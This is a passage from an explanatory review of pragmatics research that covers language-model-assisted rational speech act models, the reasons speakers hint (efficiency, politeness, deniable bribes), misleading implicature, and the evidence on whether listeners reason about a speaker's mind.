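The list of meanings matters just as much. Alan's four states don't include Barb arriving late, so in the model he can never conclude that she will arrive late. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) notes that such models typically use very restricted sets of alternatives, partly because listing every alternative is impractical. A modeller may also choose the list so that the model makes the right predictions.

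Language models can now generate the alternative utterances. *(RSA)^2* (2025), which models figurative language, used a language model to complete the speaker's line 50 times in each scene. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), speakers that compared 32 candidate utterances brought a simulated listener closer to the intended value than speakers that compared 10.

In a 2025 study, Tsvilodub and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to replace the hand-written parts of the bartender model one at a time. In the fullest version, GPT-4o-mini proposed the customer's possible goals, the questions she might have asked and the bartender's possible replies. It also judged whether replies were true and how useful each item would be. The equations then combined these judgements. This version matched people's replies about as well as the model with hand-written parts.

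GPT-4o-mini's usefulness ratings correlated at 0.92 with people's, but it was less reliable at judging whether longer replies were true, which probably explains why some versions offered Chardonnay too often. The goals it proposed mostly concerned the item the customer had asked for, whereas people thought of more varied goals, often social ones. The researchers also had to add the replies "offer nothing" and "offer everything" themselves, because a sample of ten did not always include them, so the method still needed some work from a modeller.

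Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, extended the approach to other tasks in three case studies. The studies did not use the rational speech act equations, but each addressed the same problem of alternatives. Language models proposed and evaluated utterances or meanings, and fixed rules determined the final choice.

The first case study was a reference game with written descriptions of coloured shapes in a room. GPT-3.5 proposed descriptions of the target scene and judged whether each was also true of the other scenes. If none was true of the target alone, it added detail to the best ones and tried again, up to five times. With four or eight other scenes, this method produced more distinctive descriptions than GPT-3.5 did from a single prompt. With only one other scene, there was no clear difference. Judging truth was again the weak point,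 since the program sometimes kept adding detail to descriptions that a human checker found sufficient.

The second study used odd wording such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die", which suggests Bart didn't kill the sheriff in the ordinary way. For each possible situation, the program generated three ordinary ways of describing it. If one was simpler than the speaker's words, the program ruled that situation out, since a speaker who meant it would probably have used the simpler phrase. Across 15 short stories, the program chose the intended reading about 80% of the time for both odd and ordinary wording. GPT-3.5 with a single prompt chose the typical situation in both cases, so it was almost always right about ordinary wording but almost always wrong about odd wording.

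The third study covered a wider range of implicatures. In one story, someone asks Betsy how their friend Alex did at a talent show, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." The program checked her reply against a list of Gricean maxims and identified the one she had most plausibly broken. It then generated four explanations of what she might mean and chose the answer option that matched most of them. The researchers tested it on 120 story-and-reply combinations, which they also gave to 285 people, and on 20 items from earlier research.

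Across the language models tested, the program chose the intended meaning more often than the same model did from a single prompt, and the distribution of its answers was closer to people's. But checking the maxims contributed little. The program flagged almost every maxim as broken, more readily than people did. A version that generated explanations without the maxims also beat the single prompt, though it was somewhat less accurate than the full program. People rated the generated explanations about as natural as the ones the researchers had written.

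In this program, finding plausible messages, the step that Grice's pattern lacks, seems to have mattered more than testing them against the maxims, though Tsvilodub and colleagues call this conclusion speculative. The program improved accuracy with the weaker language models, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama, but with GPT-4o a single prompt did about as well as the whole procedure.

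## Why speakers leave intentions unstated

If Barb only wanted Alan to know that she isn't going to Paul's party, "no" would be her best reply. "I have to work" takes longer to say, and he might misunderstand it. Speakers rely on inference anyway, mainly to save effort, to be polite, or to be able to deny what they meant. The reason also affects what the listener can infer. A tactful friend often means something worse than her words suggest, and a driver who hints at a bribe is probably unsure whether the officer would accept one.

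### Slow speech and fast inference

Levinson (2024) argues in *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics* that pragmatics fills the gap between how fast people can talk and how fast they can understand speech, because a speaker can convey more in the same time if she leaves part of her message for the listener to infer. People can produce at most seven or eight syllables a second. Across languages, speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, whereas a typical broadband connection carries 30 million or more. Yet people can easily understand a recording of fast speech played at three times its speed, and probably at four times.

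The sped-up recordings show only that listeners can take in words quickly. The delay of about 70 milliseconds that Boux and Pulvermüller measured for indirect replies is better evidence that listeners can also infer unstated messages quickly. At top speed, a speaker says about half a syllable in that time.

"I have to work" has four syllables, and "No, I'm not going, because I have to work" has eleven, so Barb saves about a second by leaving Alan to infer the rest. Saving time explains why she doesn't spell out how her job bears on the party, but it hardly explains why she leaves out the "no", which would add only one syllable. It explains polite requests even less well, since "If you could pass the guacamole, that would be awesome" is more than twice as long as "Pass the guacamole".

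A listener who thinks a speaker left something out only to save effort should fill in the ordinary details and assume the speaker would have mentioned anything unusual. That assumption can be disastrous. In 1990 the crew of Avianca Flight 052, approaching New York, repeatedly told controllers that they needed priority and were running out of fuel, but never used the word "emergency". According to Levinson, the controllers concluded that the situation wasn't critical, because people who avoid the strongest term normally don't mean it. The plane crashed and 73 people died.

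### Politeness

Penelope Brown and Levinson had earlier developed *politeness theory*, which explains indirectness by people's concern for *face*, the approval and autonomy that a person can claim from others. A request threatens the hearer's face. The threat is greater if he and the speaker are not close, if he has more power than she does, or if she is asking for a lot. As Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, describe the theory, a greater threat should move the speaker further along a scale of strategies:

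- Positive politeness: friendliness, sympathy and compliments.
- Negative politeness: deference, apologies and hedges.
- On-record indirectness: customary forms such as "Can you...?"
- Off-record indirectness: hints, which let the speaker deny having asked at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Barb may have answered indirectly because she thought it less likely to hurt Alan's feelings. Tact also changes what a listener should infer. If parents tell their daughter her recital "wasn't perfect", and she knows they hate to upset her, she should suspect it was dreadful. The same words from a blunt teacher might mean she played one wrong note.

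Lee and Pinker tested whether greater threats to face make people more likely to hint. They asked 114 people to predict how a new employee would ask a colleague for help with a difficult analysis. The story had eight versions, which differed in the colleague's rank, how well the two knew each other, and how much time the job would take. The five possible wordings ranged from "Please help me out with this analysis" to "I'm probably going to miss the deadline because of this problem."

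As the stakes rose, people moved from the blunt request to the apologetic one, as politeness theory predicts, but they didn't move to the hints. The apologetic request was the most popular choice in every version, with 34% to 60% of the answers, and the two hints together got 21% to 34%.

In three other stories, by contrast, people chose a hint 91% of the time for a man propositioning a woman after a date, 86% for a professor threatening a student, and 58% for a driver bribing a police officer. Only the bribery story matched the most demanding version of the favour in how much it threatened the hearer's face, so extra politeness can't explain the preference for hints. The comparison depends on the wordings offered, and more people might have chosen a better hint about the analysis. But earlier researchers also found that people often rate hints as less polite than deferential requests. Some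 hints are plainly rude, such as "Didn't I already ask you to empty the dishwasher?"

### Bribing a police officer

A speaker who asks a colleague for a favour imposes on him, but knows roughly how he will see the request. A driver who wants to bribe a police officer doesn't know whether the officer will take the money or arrest him. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, argue that hints are useful under this kind of uncertainty, because a willing officer can accept a veiled offer and an unwilling one can't prove there was an offer.

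Suppose, for illustration, that a bribe costs 50, a ticket 100 and an arrest 5,000, and that half of all officers take bribes.

| What the driver does | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Offers a bribe openly | 50 | 5,000 | 2,525 |
| Hints at a bribe | 50 | 100 | 75 |

Hinting is the best choice because of the table's assumption that a corrupt officer always acts on a hint and an honest one never does. Pinker and colleagues show that if both kinds of officer were equally likely to act on a given remark, hinting would never be the best choice. If both acted on it half the time, for example, the hint would cost 1,312.50 on average, far more than silence. The driver's best choice would then be either to say nothing or to offer the money openly, and an open offer would be better only if fewer than about 1% of officers were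 honest. That threshold is the extra cost of a ticket over a bribe, 50, divided by the extra cost of an arrest over a bribe, 4,950.

An honest officer and a corrupt one might respond differently even if they understand the remark in the same way, because some innocent drivers also say things like "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here", and an honest officer could face a charge of false arrest if the arrest fails. Lee and Pinker imagine a corrupt officer who acts once he is 80% sure he is hearing a bribe, and an honest one who waits until he is 99% sure.

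A driver can choose a remark that only a corrupt officer would act on. Suppose that one driver in ten wants to offer a bribe, and that half of these make the remark, as do one in a hundred innocent drivers. Using the pragmatic listener's rule, an officer who hears it should be about 85% sure it is a bribe. That is enough for the corrupt officer to act, but not for the honest one. No innocent driver says "If I give you a fifty, will you just let me go?", so both officers would act on that.

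With these costs, though, hinting saves only 25 on average, and it would be no better than silence if honest officers arrested just over 1% of the drivers who hinted. If the ticket cost 500, hinting would be better than silence until they arrested 10%. The model therefore explains hinting best when staying silent is expensive or when honest officers almost never act on a hint.

Lee and Pinker tested the model on Harvard undergraduates, who imagined driving through a fictional former Soviet republic. For each of eight counties, the students learned what proportion of officers were honest and what a bribe, a ticket and an arrest would cost. They then divided 100 points among four wordings, from an open offer to "I've really learned my lesson." They preferred vaguer wordings where more officers were honest, and more direct ones where the ticket was relatively expensive. They also thought an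 honest officer was less likely to arrest someone for a veiled offer than a corrupt officer was to accept it, an assumption the model depends on.

This support is modest because Lee and Pinker analysed the answers of only 23 students, who had first done practice rounds that taught them how bribes could fail. The answers also show how students expect police officers to behave rather than how officers do behave.

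### Hints that fool nobody

Even in counties where every officer took bribes, the students were often vaguer than the costs alone would justify. People also hint when they face no risk of arrest. A magazine writer on assignment to bribe his way into restaurants without a reservation was afraid of being refused, and used phrases such as "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation."

Pinker and colleagues explain this with the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people sort their relationships into a few types, mainly authority, sharing and exchange. A head waiter normally has authority over who sits where, but a bribe treats him as a trading partner. If he objects, the diner faces awkwardness, as the driver faces arrest. If he is willing to take the bribe, a hint is enough.

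Adults seldom misunderstand an invitation to "come up and see my etchings", but Pinker and colleagues argue that the hint still keeps the offer out of common ground. If Harry says this and Sally declines, both know that she has turned down sex. Yet she can wonder whether he thinks she missed the point, and he can wonder whether she thinks he missed her refusal. They can therefore go on acting as friends, a pretense they couldn't keep up if he had asked outright. For this to work, it only has to be possible for Harry to deny that he made an offer, even if the denial isn't plausible. Direct words are also easier for a third person to repeat, because they can be understood without an explanation of the setting.

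Listeners should perhaps be less inclined to assume that a speaker means what she implies if they know she likes to be able to deny it later. Gotzner and Scontras (2026) tested this in *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals While Managing Social Relationships*. Participants read remarks such as "not good", said of a CV, and rated what the speaker meant on a scale from "good" to "bad". Some speakers habitually confirmed what they had implied when asked, and others habitually denied it. Participants were less inclined to interpret "not good" as "bad" when the speaker habitually denied what she had implied.

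Gotzner and Scontras also asked why "not good" tends to mean "bad" while "not bad" rarely means "good". They found a reliable difference for speakers who used loopholes but not for those who stood by their implications, and concluded that listeners expect people to use loopholes for criticism. This evidence is weaker, because the estimated difference for the loophole speaker was 0.31, with a plausible range that nearly reached zero. Separate experiments with a considerate speaker and a relentlessly positive one gave estimates almost as large, 0.24 and 0.25, though these were not reliable.

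### Misleading, lying and taking it back

Being able to deny an implied message benefits a speaker only if people treat it differently from a stated one, as the law sometimes does. *Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) discusses a man named Bronston, who was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." His answer was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself. A court convicted him of perjury, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

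In three experiments, Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018, *Saying, presupposing and implicating*) found that people think speakers are less committed to what they implicate than to what they say. Speakers who conveyed something false also lost less of their reputation if they had only implied it. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) review possible reasons for the difference, including that hearers work out an implicature themselves and so share responsibility for it, and that it is easier to tell what speakers have committed themselves to when they say it.

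Promises seem to work differently. In the three studies in *Commitment and communication*, people held speakers to what they meant by a promise, not just to what they said, especially if the other person would rely on it. In a related thesis, Bonalumi reports that people blamed speakers for breaking a promise that someone had relied on, even if it was only implied, but not for breaking an explicit promise that nobody had relied on. So if Barb hints that she will come, Alan cancels his own plans, and she doesn't show up, he is unlikely to accept "I never said I would" as an excuse.

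In *Communication and deniability*, Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023) tested such denials directly. In one of their stories, Thelma asks Tommy where he has been, and he says he went to the laundry room. She later learns he was with another student, Sara. When she confronts him, he says he only meant that he was helping Sara with the washing machine. Tommy is Thelma's boyfriend in one version, which gives him a motive to mislead her, and her brother in the other.

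In the first experiment, 507 people rated how much they would blame the speaker for misleading them. The odds of a higher rating were 1.86 times as great when he had a motive, and his denial made no reliable difference. In the second, 752 people judged what he had originally meant. His denial made them more likely to accept his new explanation, whether or not he had a motive. Merely learning that the obvious interpretation was false had a similar effect.

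People thus seem to revise their view of what a speaker meant without forgiving him for the false belief he caused. Bonalumi and colleagues suspect that some participants privately doubted the denial but were reluctant to contradict the speaker about his own intentions. If so, people believe denials less often than the second experiment suggests.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues in *Just saying, just kidding* that insinuation protects speakers considerably but not completely. Others can hold them to an unstated message if every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it. By this test, a driver who says he has learned his lesson can't be held to an unstated message, but a gangster who looks round a shop and says it "would be a real shame if something happened to it" can. Camp finds a similar pattern in the law on speech that serves a crime.

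### Speakers who are not cooperating

Bribes, threats and evasions are a problem for Grice, whose derivation begins by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and he answers, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." Everyone in court understands that he is implying he wasn't at the bank, including a prosecutor who is sure he is trying to hide the truth.

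Asher and Lascarides argue that Grice's reasoning needs a strong form of cooperation, in which people normally adopt each other's conversational goals. A questioner wants a true answer, so the other person tries to give one. If the prosecutor doesn't believe the other person is doing this, he has no grounds for treating the remark about the hospital as an answer. On Grice's account, he should learn no more from it than from "I'm six feet tall."

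Mitchell Green offers a Gricean reply: a speaker needs to adopt only as much of the questioner's purpose as the conversation requires, and a question requires a complete answer if the speaker can give one. Asher and Lascarides object that this purpose still belongs to the questioner, and nothing makes a hostile witness share it. They add that relevance alone is too weak, because a comment on the question would be relevant without answering it. A Gricean could also reply that the remark would have been an answer if the speaker had been cooperating. But that doesn't explain why a jealous man who already distrusts his girlfriend is justified in being angry when her hint turns out to be false.

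Their solution separates cooperating from *rhetorical cooperativity*, which means making the kind of reply that a cooperative speaker would make. The defendant does this, so his remark counts as an answer whatever his motives. Hostility affects whether the implicature is *safe*, meaning that others can reliably treat it as something he has publicly committed himself to.

*Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on an earlier paper by Asher and Lascarides, defends more of Grice's account than that paper does. It argues that people must cooperate linguistically even when their other interests conflict. The two positions are still similar, because both require the defendant to take part in the exchange of question and answer without requiring him to want the prosecutor to learn the truth.

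Grice's derivation still works if the listener assumes only that the speaker wants to seem cooperative. The defendant wants this because his answer can help him only if the jury understands what it implies. The jurors can then work out that he is denying he was at the bank, and still conclude that he was there.

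## Whether adult listeners reason about the speaker's mind

Jurors who suspect a defendant have to think about what he wants them to believe. Alan has less need to think about Barb's mind, since he could infer "no" from his question and the usual facts about jobs and parties alone. According to Grice and the rational speech act model, he also considers why she chose to mention her job, but a correct answer doesn't show whether he did.

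Some theorists think listeners always reason about the speaker's mind. Schieche, Mahal and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind*, attribute this view to Sperber and Wilson, who treat pragmatic understanding as a specialised part of theory of mind. If they are right, a listener must attribute an intention to the speaker to understand any remark.

Other researchers think that tracking another person's mind takes too much effort for ordinary talk, so people do it only when easier cues fail. The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod argue that people in conversation slip into using the same words and constructions, which leads them to understand the situation in similar ways. Each can then mostly rely on their own understanding, and they clear up the occasional mismatch by talking. Boaz Keysar and others propose that listeners first interpret a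 remark from their own point of view and adjust the interpretation afterwards if necessary.

A third possibility is that pragmatic skill is partly a separate ability. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos distinguish *linguistic-pragmatics*, for which a good command of the language is enough, from *social-pragmatics*, which also requires theory of mind. On their account, the situation determines which of the two a listener needs, so the same kind of implicature may require theory of mind on some occasions but not others.

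### The broken heater

Testing these views requires a remark whose meaning changes with what the speaker knows. Trott and Bergen (2018), in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, wrote eight pairs of short stories that end in such remarks. In one pair, you are driving through Michigan in the cold with your friend Jonathan and stop for fuel. In the first version, you both go into the shop, and when you return to the car you both see a warning light that means the heater is broken. In the second, the light comes on while Jonathan is still in the shop. In both versions, he then shivers and says, "Man, it's really cold in here."

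In one pair of stories, the reader knows that a heater is broken, and Jonathan makes a remark that could be a request to turn it on. He is probably making that request if he hasn't seen the light that shows the heater is broken, but he can hardly be making it if he has. Readers who relied only on their own knowledge would interpret the remark the same way in both versions. The stories never state what the speaker knows, so readers have to infer it from who was present. In another pair, a teenager admires your fries, and she either has or hasn't read the pamphlet that lists potatoes among her allergies.

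After the story disappeared from the screen, participants chose the better paraphrase of the last remark. For Jonathan's remark, the options were "Could you turn on the heater?" and a complaint that the heater was broken. Trott and Bergen used this task in two experiments. In a third, they asked participants whether the speaker was making a request.

| Experiment | Readers | Request, if speaker doesn't know of the obstacle | Request, if speaker knows |
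|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a paraphrase | 42 | 76% | 30% |
| Choose a paraphrase (repeat) | 78 | 71% | 29% |
| "Is he making a request?" | 82 | 57% | 42% |

Trott and Bergen ran the third experiment because the paraphrases had a flaw. The complaint paraphrase mentions the broken heater, so a reader could reject it just because Jonathan didn't know about the heater, without deciding what he meant. With the plainer question, the effect of the speaker's knowledge fell from more than 40 percentage points to 15. They suggest that listeners have to notice what the speaker knows and then use it to interpret him, and that some readers in the third experiment did only the first.

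They also tested whether readers simply tend to interpret a remark as a request when the speaker knows less than the reader does. In a further experiment, both characters knew about the obstacle, and the speaker either did or didn't know a way round it. Readers interpreted the remark as a request 68% of the time when he knew a way round it and 31% when he didn't. Their interpretations therefore depended on what the speaker knew, not just on whether he was ignorant of something.

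The readers used the speaker's knowledge without being told to. When Trott and Bergen asked them afterwards what the repeat experiment was about, only 6% mentioned tracking what characters knew. This is good evidence that adults can interpret a hint by considering the speaker's mind, and often do. It is weaker evidence that they always do, because Trott and Bergen had removed every other clue to which reading was right. Readers could decide only by thinking about Jonathan, and they had as much time as they liked. A listener who considers the speaker's mind only when easier cues fail would have behaved the same way.

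### Whether it happens quickly and unprompted

Better evidence that listeners reason about the speaker's mind early comes from the word "some". As Mill noticed, the step from "some" to "not all" depends on what the speaker knows. Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, had people read sentences containing "some" at their own pace. In some contexts the speaker should have known whether "all" was true, and in others she only might have. This difference immediately affected which inference readers drew. It had no effect when the sentence stated the "not all" meaning outright, so readers were not just reacting to how well-informed the speaker was.

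People also take account of what bystanders know, at least when they have attention to spare. In *Tracking Colisteners' Knowledge States During Language Comprehension*, participants read sentences that would have seemed odd without an earlier context that explained them. Researchers measured the N400, an electrical response of the brain that grows when a word is hard to fit into its context. Participants showed no sign of difficulty when they read alone, but they did when someone who hadn't received the context was in the room, as if they were partly reading from that person's perspective. This happened even when they weren't told to take that perspective, but not when they also had a demanding comprehension task. The result is evidence against the view that people track other minds only as a last resort, since nothing in the task required it, and against the view that they always do.

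Listeners also interpret messages differently depending on how well they think the speaker reasons. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* examines this with reference games. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* describes an earlier experiment of the same type, in which the speaker was a simple computer program and the players knew how it worked. The players took its messages literally. This suggests that people consider the sender as well as the words when they infer unstated meaning.

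### Why some people do it more than others

In the first heater experiment, the speaker's knowledge influenced 81% of readers to some degree, but only 17% followed it every time, and 19% ignored it or moved in the opposite direction. To test whether mentalising skill explained these differences, Trott and Bergen had readers in their second and third experiments read Ernest Hemingway's story *The End of Something*, in which a couple quarrel while fishing and break up. Hemingway leaves the characters' feelings unstated. The readers answered questions such as what Nick means when he says "It isn't fun anymore." They earned two points for saying that he wants to end the relationship and none for saying that he means the fishing.

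Readers with higher scores on these questions were more influenced by what Jonathan and the other speakers knew. This was true in both experiments and remained true after Trott and Bergen controlled for how well readers understood the plot. Whether a reader mentioned the characters' thoughts without prompting made no reliable difference.

Controlling for reading comprehension was sensible, but the measure was crude. Half the readers scored at least 9.5 out of 10 on the plot questions, so it could hardly separate good readers from very good ones. Scores on the Hemingway questions had also correlated weakly with IQ when other researchers developed the test, so general intelligence may explain part of the link.

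Trott and Bergen's later study, *When Do Comprehenders Mentalize for Pragmatic Inference?* (2020), also complicates the finding. Mentalising skill predicted how well people reported what a character knew, and how well they interpreted a remark when the story stated that knowledge outright. It predicted performance weakly or not at all when people had to work out the character's knowledge from indirect evidence before interpreting the remark. Readers in the third heater experiment had done roughly the same thing, but there the link had been reliable. Trott and Bergen concluded that people mentalise flexibly, depending on how directly a task involves knowledge.

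*Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) separates mentalising from general reasoning better because it measures both. In its game, a player sees three coloured shapes and a message from an earlier player, who could send only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle". Some rounds are fairly easy. If the objects are a red square, a red triangle and a blue circle, and the message is "red", the sender probably means the square, since he could have said "triangle" for the triangle but had no other word for the square. The harder rounds replace the red square with a red circle. "Red" then fits the red circle and the triangle, and "circle" fits both circles, but "triangle" fits only the triangle. A careful sender who meant the triangle would have said "triangle", which leaves the red circle.

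Michael Franke and Judith Degen had earlier studied 51 people and found that some guessed between the two red objects in both kinds of round, some solved only the easy rounds, and some solved both kinds. The new study found the same spread among 254 people, 167 of whom also took tests of logical reasoning, working memory and theory of mind, with two tests for each. Players who were better at logical reasoning or at theory of mind drew more of the inferences. Working memory made no detectable difference. When players explained their choices, some gave the full argument about what the sender could have said instead. Others called their choice a 50/50 guess or said they liked blue more than red.

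So theory of mind seems to contribute something that logic doesn't, though this game is much more like a logic puzzle than Alan's conversation is. Someone who would be unable to follow the harder rounds may easily understand "I have to work" in ordinary conversation.

### What brain scans can and cannot settle

Researchers can also look at the brain. When people think about someone else's beliefs, for example to predict where he will look for something that has moved without his knowledge, certain regions become more active. The main ones are the *temporo-parietal junction*, above and behind each ear, the *medial prefrontal cortex*, behind the forehead, and the *precuneus*, towards the back of the brain's inner surface. If understanding an indirect remark involves thinking about the speaker's mind, these regions should respond more strongly to indirect remarks than to direct ones.

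In many studies, adult listeners do reason about the speaker's mind. Van Ackeren and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains while showing them sentences such as "It is hot here" with a picture of either a desert or a room with a closed window. Regions linked to theory of mind responded more when the picture made the sentence a request, as the closed window does. So did regions involved in movement, perhaps because a request calls for an action. Bašnáková and colleagues used dialogues. In one, a student is told that it is hard to give a good presentation, a remark Holtgraves had also studied. This is a tactful no if he asked whether his own presentation was convincing, but a direct answer if he asked what preparing one is like. Indirect replies again produced more activity in theory of mind regions, and the tactful ones also engaged regions associated with emotion.

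Bašnáková and colleagues found much the same with a simulated job interview. When a candidate says that she read a lot of books in German during college, this is a direct answer if the interviewer asked how she learned basic German, but an excuse if the interviewer asked whether she has taken any certified courses. Hauptman, Blank and Fedorenko later combined imaging studies of ten kinds of non-literal language, including indirect speech acts. They found six clusters of activity, most of them in the language network or the theory-of-mind network. All six were in the left half of the brain, although many researchers consider the right temporo-parietal junction the most important region for reasoning about beliefs.

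This activity doesn't prove that listeners use theory of mind to understand the remarks, because a brain region may do more than one job. The temporo-parietal junction also responds in tasks that involve attention, and Boux and Pulvermüller point out that indirect replies are less predictable than direct ones, less similar in meaning to the question and harder to interpret with certainty. Suppose a region becomes more active in 90% of tasks that require thinking about minds and in 40% of tasks that don't. If a new task is equally likely to be of either kind, seeing the region become more active raises the probability that the task requires thinking about minds from 50% to only 69%.

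Second, listeners might think about the speaker without needing to do so to understand her. They could get the message from the context and only then consider why she put it so delicately, and the scan would look the same. In the study with the desert and the window, participants had to judge each time whether the speaker wanted something from them, and Trott and Bergen suspect this made them think about her wishes more than they normally would.

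Thirdly, the direct and indirect remarks usually also differed in the type of act, a problem Boux and Pulvermüller found in the behavioural studies as well. The job candidate's sentence, for example, is an answer in one case and an excuse in the other. *Theory of Mind and the brain substrates of direct and indirect communicative action understanding* (Tomasello, Boux and Pulvermüller, 2025) reviews evidence that the type of act matters by itself. In one study, people heard a single word such as "flower" used either to name an object or to ask for it. Requests produced more activity in the right temporo-parietal junction within a tenth of a second. In another study, the sentence "You will analyze the survey data this week" served either as a request or as a reply to a question. The request engaged the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction on both sides more strongly than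 the reply did, even though the request was direct. Promises produced a broadly similar pattern.

Van Ackeren and colleagues tried to separate the two factors in a second study. The sentence "It is quite far away" was a direct answer to a question about China, a request when someone offered to move the television closer, and an indirect reply when someone asked whether the speaker had started preparing for an exam. The indirect reply activated theory-of-mind regions more than the direct answer, while the request mainly added activity in movement regions. Boux and Pulvermüller object that the reply about the exam is also an excuse, so the type of act still changed.

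If direct requests engage the same regions, the scans can't show that indirectness requires theory of mind. Tomasello and colleagues take the results to mean that all communication involves processing what others believe and intend, though some acts involve more of this than others. This is closer to Sperber and Wilson's view than to the idea that listeners use theory of mind only occasionally. The evidence on "some" is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that implicatures from particular words, such as "some", didn't engage the theory-of-mind regions, but implicatures that depend on a whole reply did. However, *At the heart of human communication* (Bambini and Lecce, 2025) reports a newer study by Tehan and Shetreet in which "some" also engaged the theory-of-mind system.

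### Disturbing the region

A more direct test is to interfere with one of these regions and see whether understanding changes. Boux and Pulvermüller did this with *transcranial magnetic stimulation*, in which a coil held against the head delivers magnetic pulses that temporarily change activity in the area underneath. Participants made two visits, two to three weeks apart. On one they received 25 minutes of pulses over the right temporo-parietal junction, and on the other a sham coil that they couldn't tell from the real one. Each time, they then judged whether replies such as "She is vegetarian" meant yes or no. The delay of about 70 milliseconds for indirect replies was measured on the sham visits.

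If listeners need the region to understand indirect replies, real stimulation should change that delay. The delay remained for replies that were statements in both the direct and the indirect version, but it was no longer statistically reliable for replies that accepted or refused an offer. Boux and Pulvermüller concluded that they had no evidence that the region is needed for indirectness as such, though it might matter when the type of act changes too.

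Even that conclusion has little support. Their statistical models imply a delay for replies to offers of roughly 50 milliseconds after sham stimulation and 35 after real stimulation, so the delay shrank but didn't vanish. For the statements, it was about 90 and 85. To show that stimulation affected one kind of reply more than the other, they needed a reliable difference between those changes, and they acknowledge that they didn't find one. Their sample may have been too small to detect it.

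They also tested whether the pulses had affected theory of mind. Participants read that donuts were in a red box, that a man thought they were in the blue one, and that he loved or hated donuts, and then predicted which box he would open. After real stimulation they were about 4% faster overall. But pulses at this rate normally suppress a region, and in earlier studies that used them in the same place, they made people worse at such tasks. Boux and Pulvermüller call the speed-up a "paradoxical facilitation" but acknowledge that the term doesn't explain it. An earlier team had passed a weak electric current through the same region and changed people's performance both on indirect replies and on a theory-of-mind task. However, the replies in that study don't seem to have been matched for the type of act.

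This does not show that listeners manage without theory of mind. The researchers disrupted one of several regions, and did so fairly lightly, and the participants could still answer more than nine in ten questions correctly.

### A partly separate skill

The best evidence for a separate ability comes from a group of studies in Stockholm. Schieche and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 199 adults took two pragmatic tests. One measured whether people recognised from a speaker's tone that she wanted a response, and the other whether they adapted what they said to their listener. Neither score correlated with performance on a common test of theory of mind, in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Both correlated with vocabulary, at 0.32 and 0.44.

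The researchers then scanned 61 of these people while they listened to direct and indirect replies. The indirect replies engaged the theory-of-mind and language regions, as usual. But the difference between people who had scored high on both pragmatic tests and people who had scored low was elsewhere, in an area of the left parietal lobe and in the upper part of the precuneus. Only 1% of the precuneus cluster's volume overlapped with the regions that theory-of-mind studies typically find.

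The 2025 study used scans of the same people at rest. Even without a task, regions that work together tend to become more and less active at the same moments. Schieche and colleagues found that the two clusters were connected in this way, and that the strength of this connection was related to people's pragmatic scores. Neither cluster was connected to the theory-of-mind network or the language network, and the strength of the connections within and between those networks was unrelated to pragmatic skill.

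These results support what Schieche and colleagues call a partial separation between pragmatic skill and theory of mind. They would be hard to get if pragmatic skill were nothing but theory of mind applied to speech. But they depend heavily on the eyes test, and recognising that a face looks worried is quite unlike working out that Jonathan hasn't seen the warning light. Trott and Bergen had rejected the eyes test for their own experiments for this reason, and used the Hemingway story because it requires people to reason about what characters think. The lack of correlation with the eyes test therefore leaves open whether pragmatic skill depends on tracking beliefs. People might also all rely on theory of mind but differ in pragmatic skill for other reasons, just as all drivers need to see but differ mostly in judgement and experience.

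### Tracking minds in small steps

Much of the case against constant mindreading comes from a task in which a listener and a speaker sit on opposite sides of a grid of objects, some of them hidden from the speaker. The speaker asks for "the big star", but the listener can also see an even bigger star that the speaker can't. Listeners tend to look at the bigger star first, and sometimes reach for it. Keysar and others took this to mean that listeners start from their own point of view.

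Rubio-Fernandez, Berke and Jara-Ettinger, in *Tracking minds in communication*, argue that the task is to blame. The speaker follows a script, whereas ordinary people in her place add details that prevent the confusion, such as "the big star at the top". The task is also built on the assumption that people know only about what they can see, which would be a bad assumption in real life. And the listener knows from the start exactly what the speaker can see, though in most conversations he has to infer this from how she talks. When researchers left listeners uncertain about what the speaker could see, the listeners were good at working out both what she meant and what she knew.

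Rubio-Fernandez and colleagues think that mindreading happens word by word, and that earlier researchers also made the mistake of looking for it at the end of the sentence. It happens through what they call *social micro-processes*, which are quick, partial guesses about what another person is attending to, remembering or trying to single out. For example, a listener who sees a large circle, a small circle and a small star, and hears "Look at the small...", looks at the small circle before the speaker says "circle", because she wouldn't have needed to say "small" if she meant the only star. People also say "the blue cup" when there is only one cup, since colour makes it easier to find, but they drop the colour if the listener can't see the objects. Someone who has lost her dog asks a stranger whether he has seen "a dog", though she has a particular one in mind, because he doesn't know it.

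These habits are hard to explain unless speakers and listeners keep some track of each other. But a listener might have learned that people say "small" when there is a larger object of the same kind nearby, and look at the circle out of habit, just as he may treat "Can you...?" as a request without reasoning about it. Most of the examples also concern which object a speaker means, whereas Barb's reply leaves her whole message unsaid. The quick guesses that help Alan follow her words one by one don't by themselves tell him that she is refusing.

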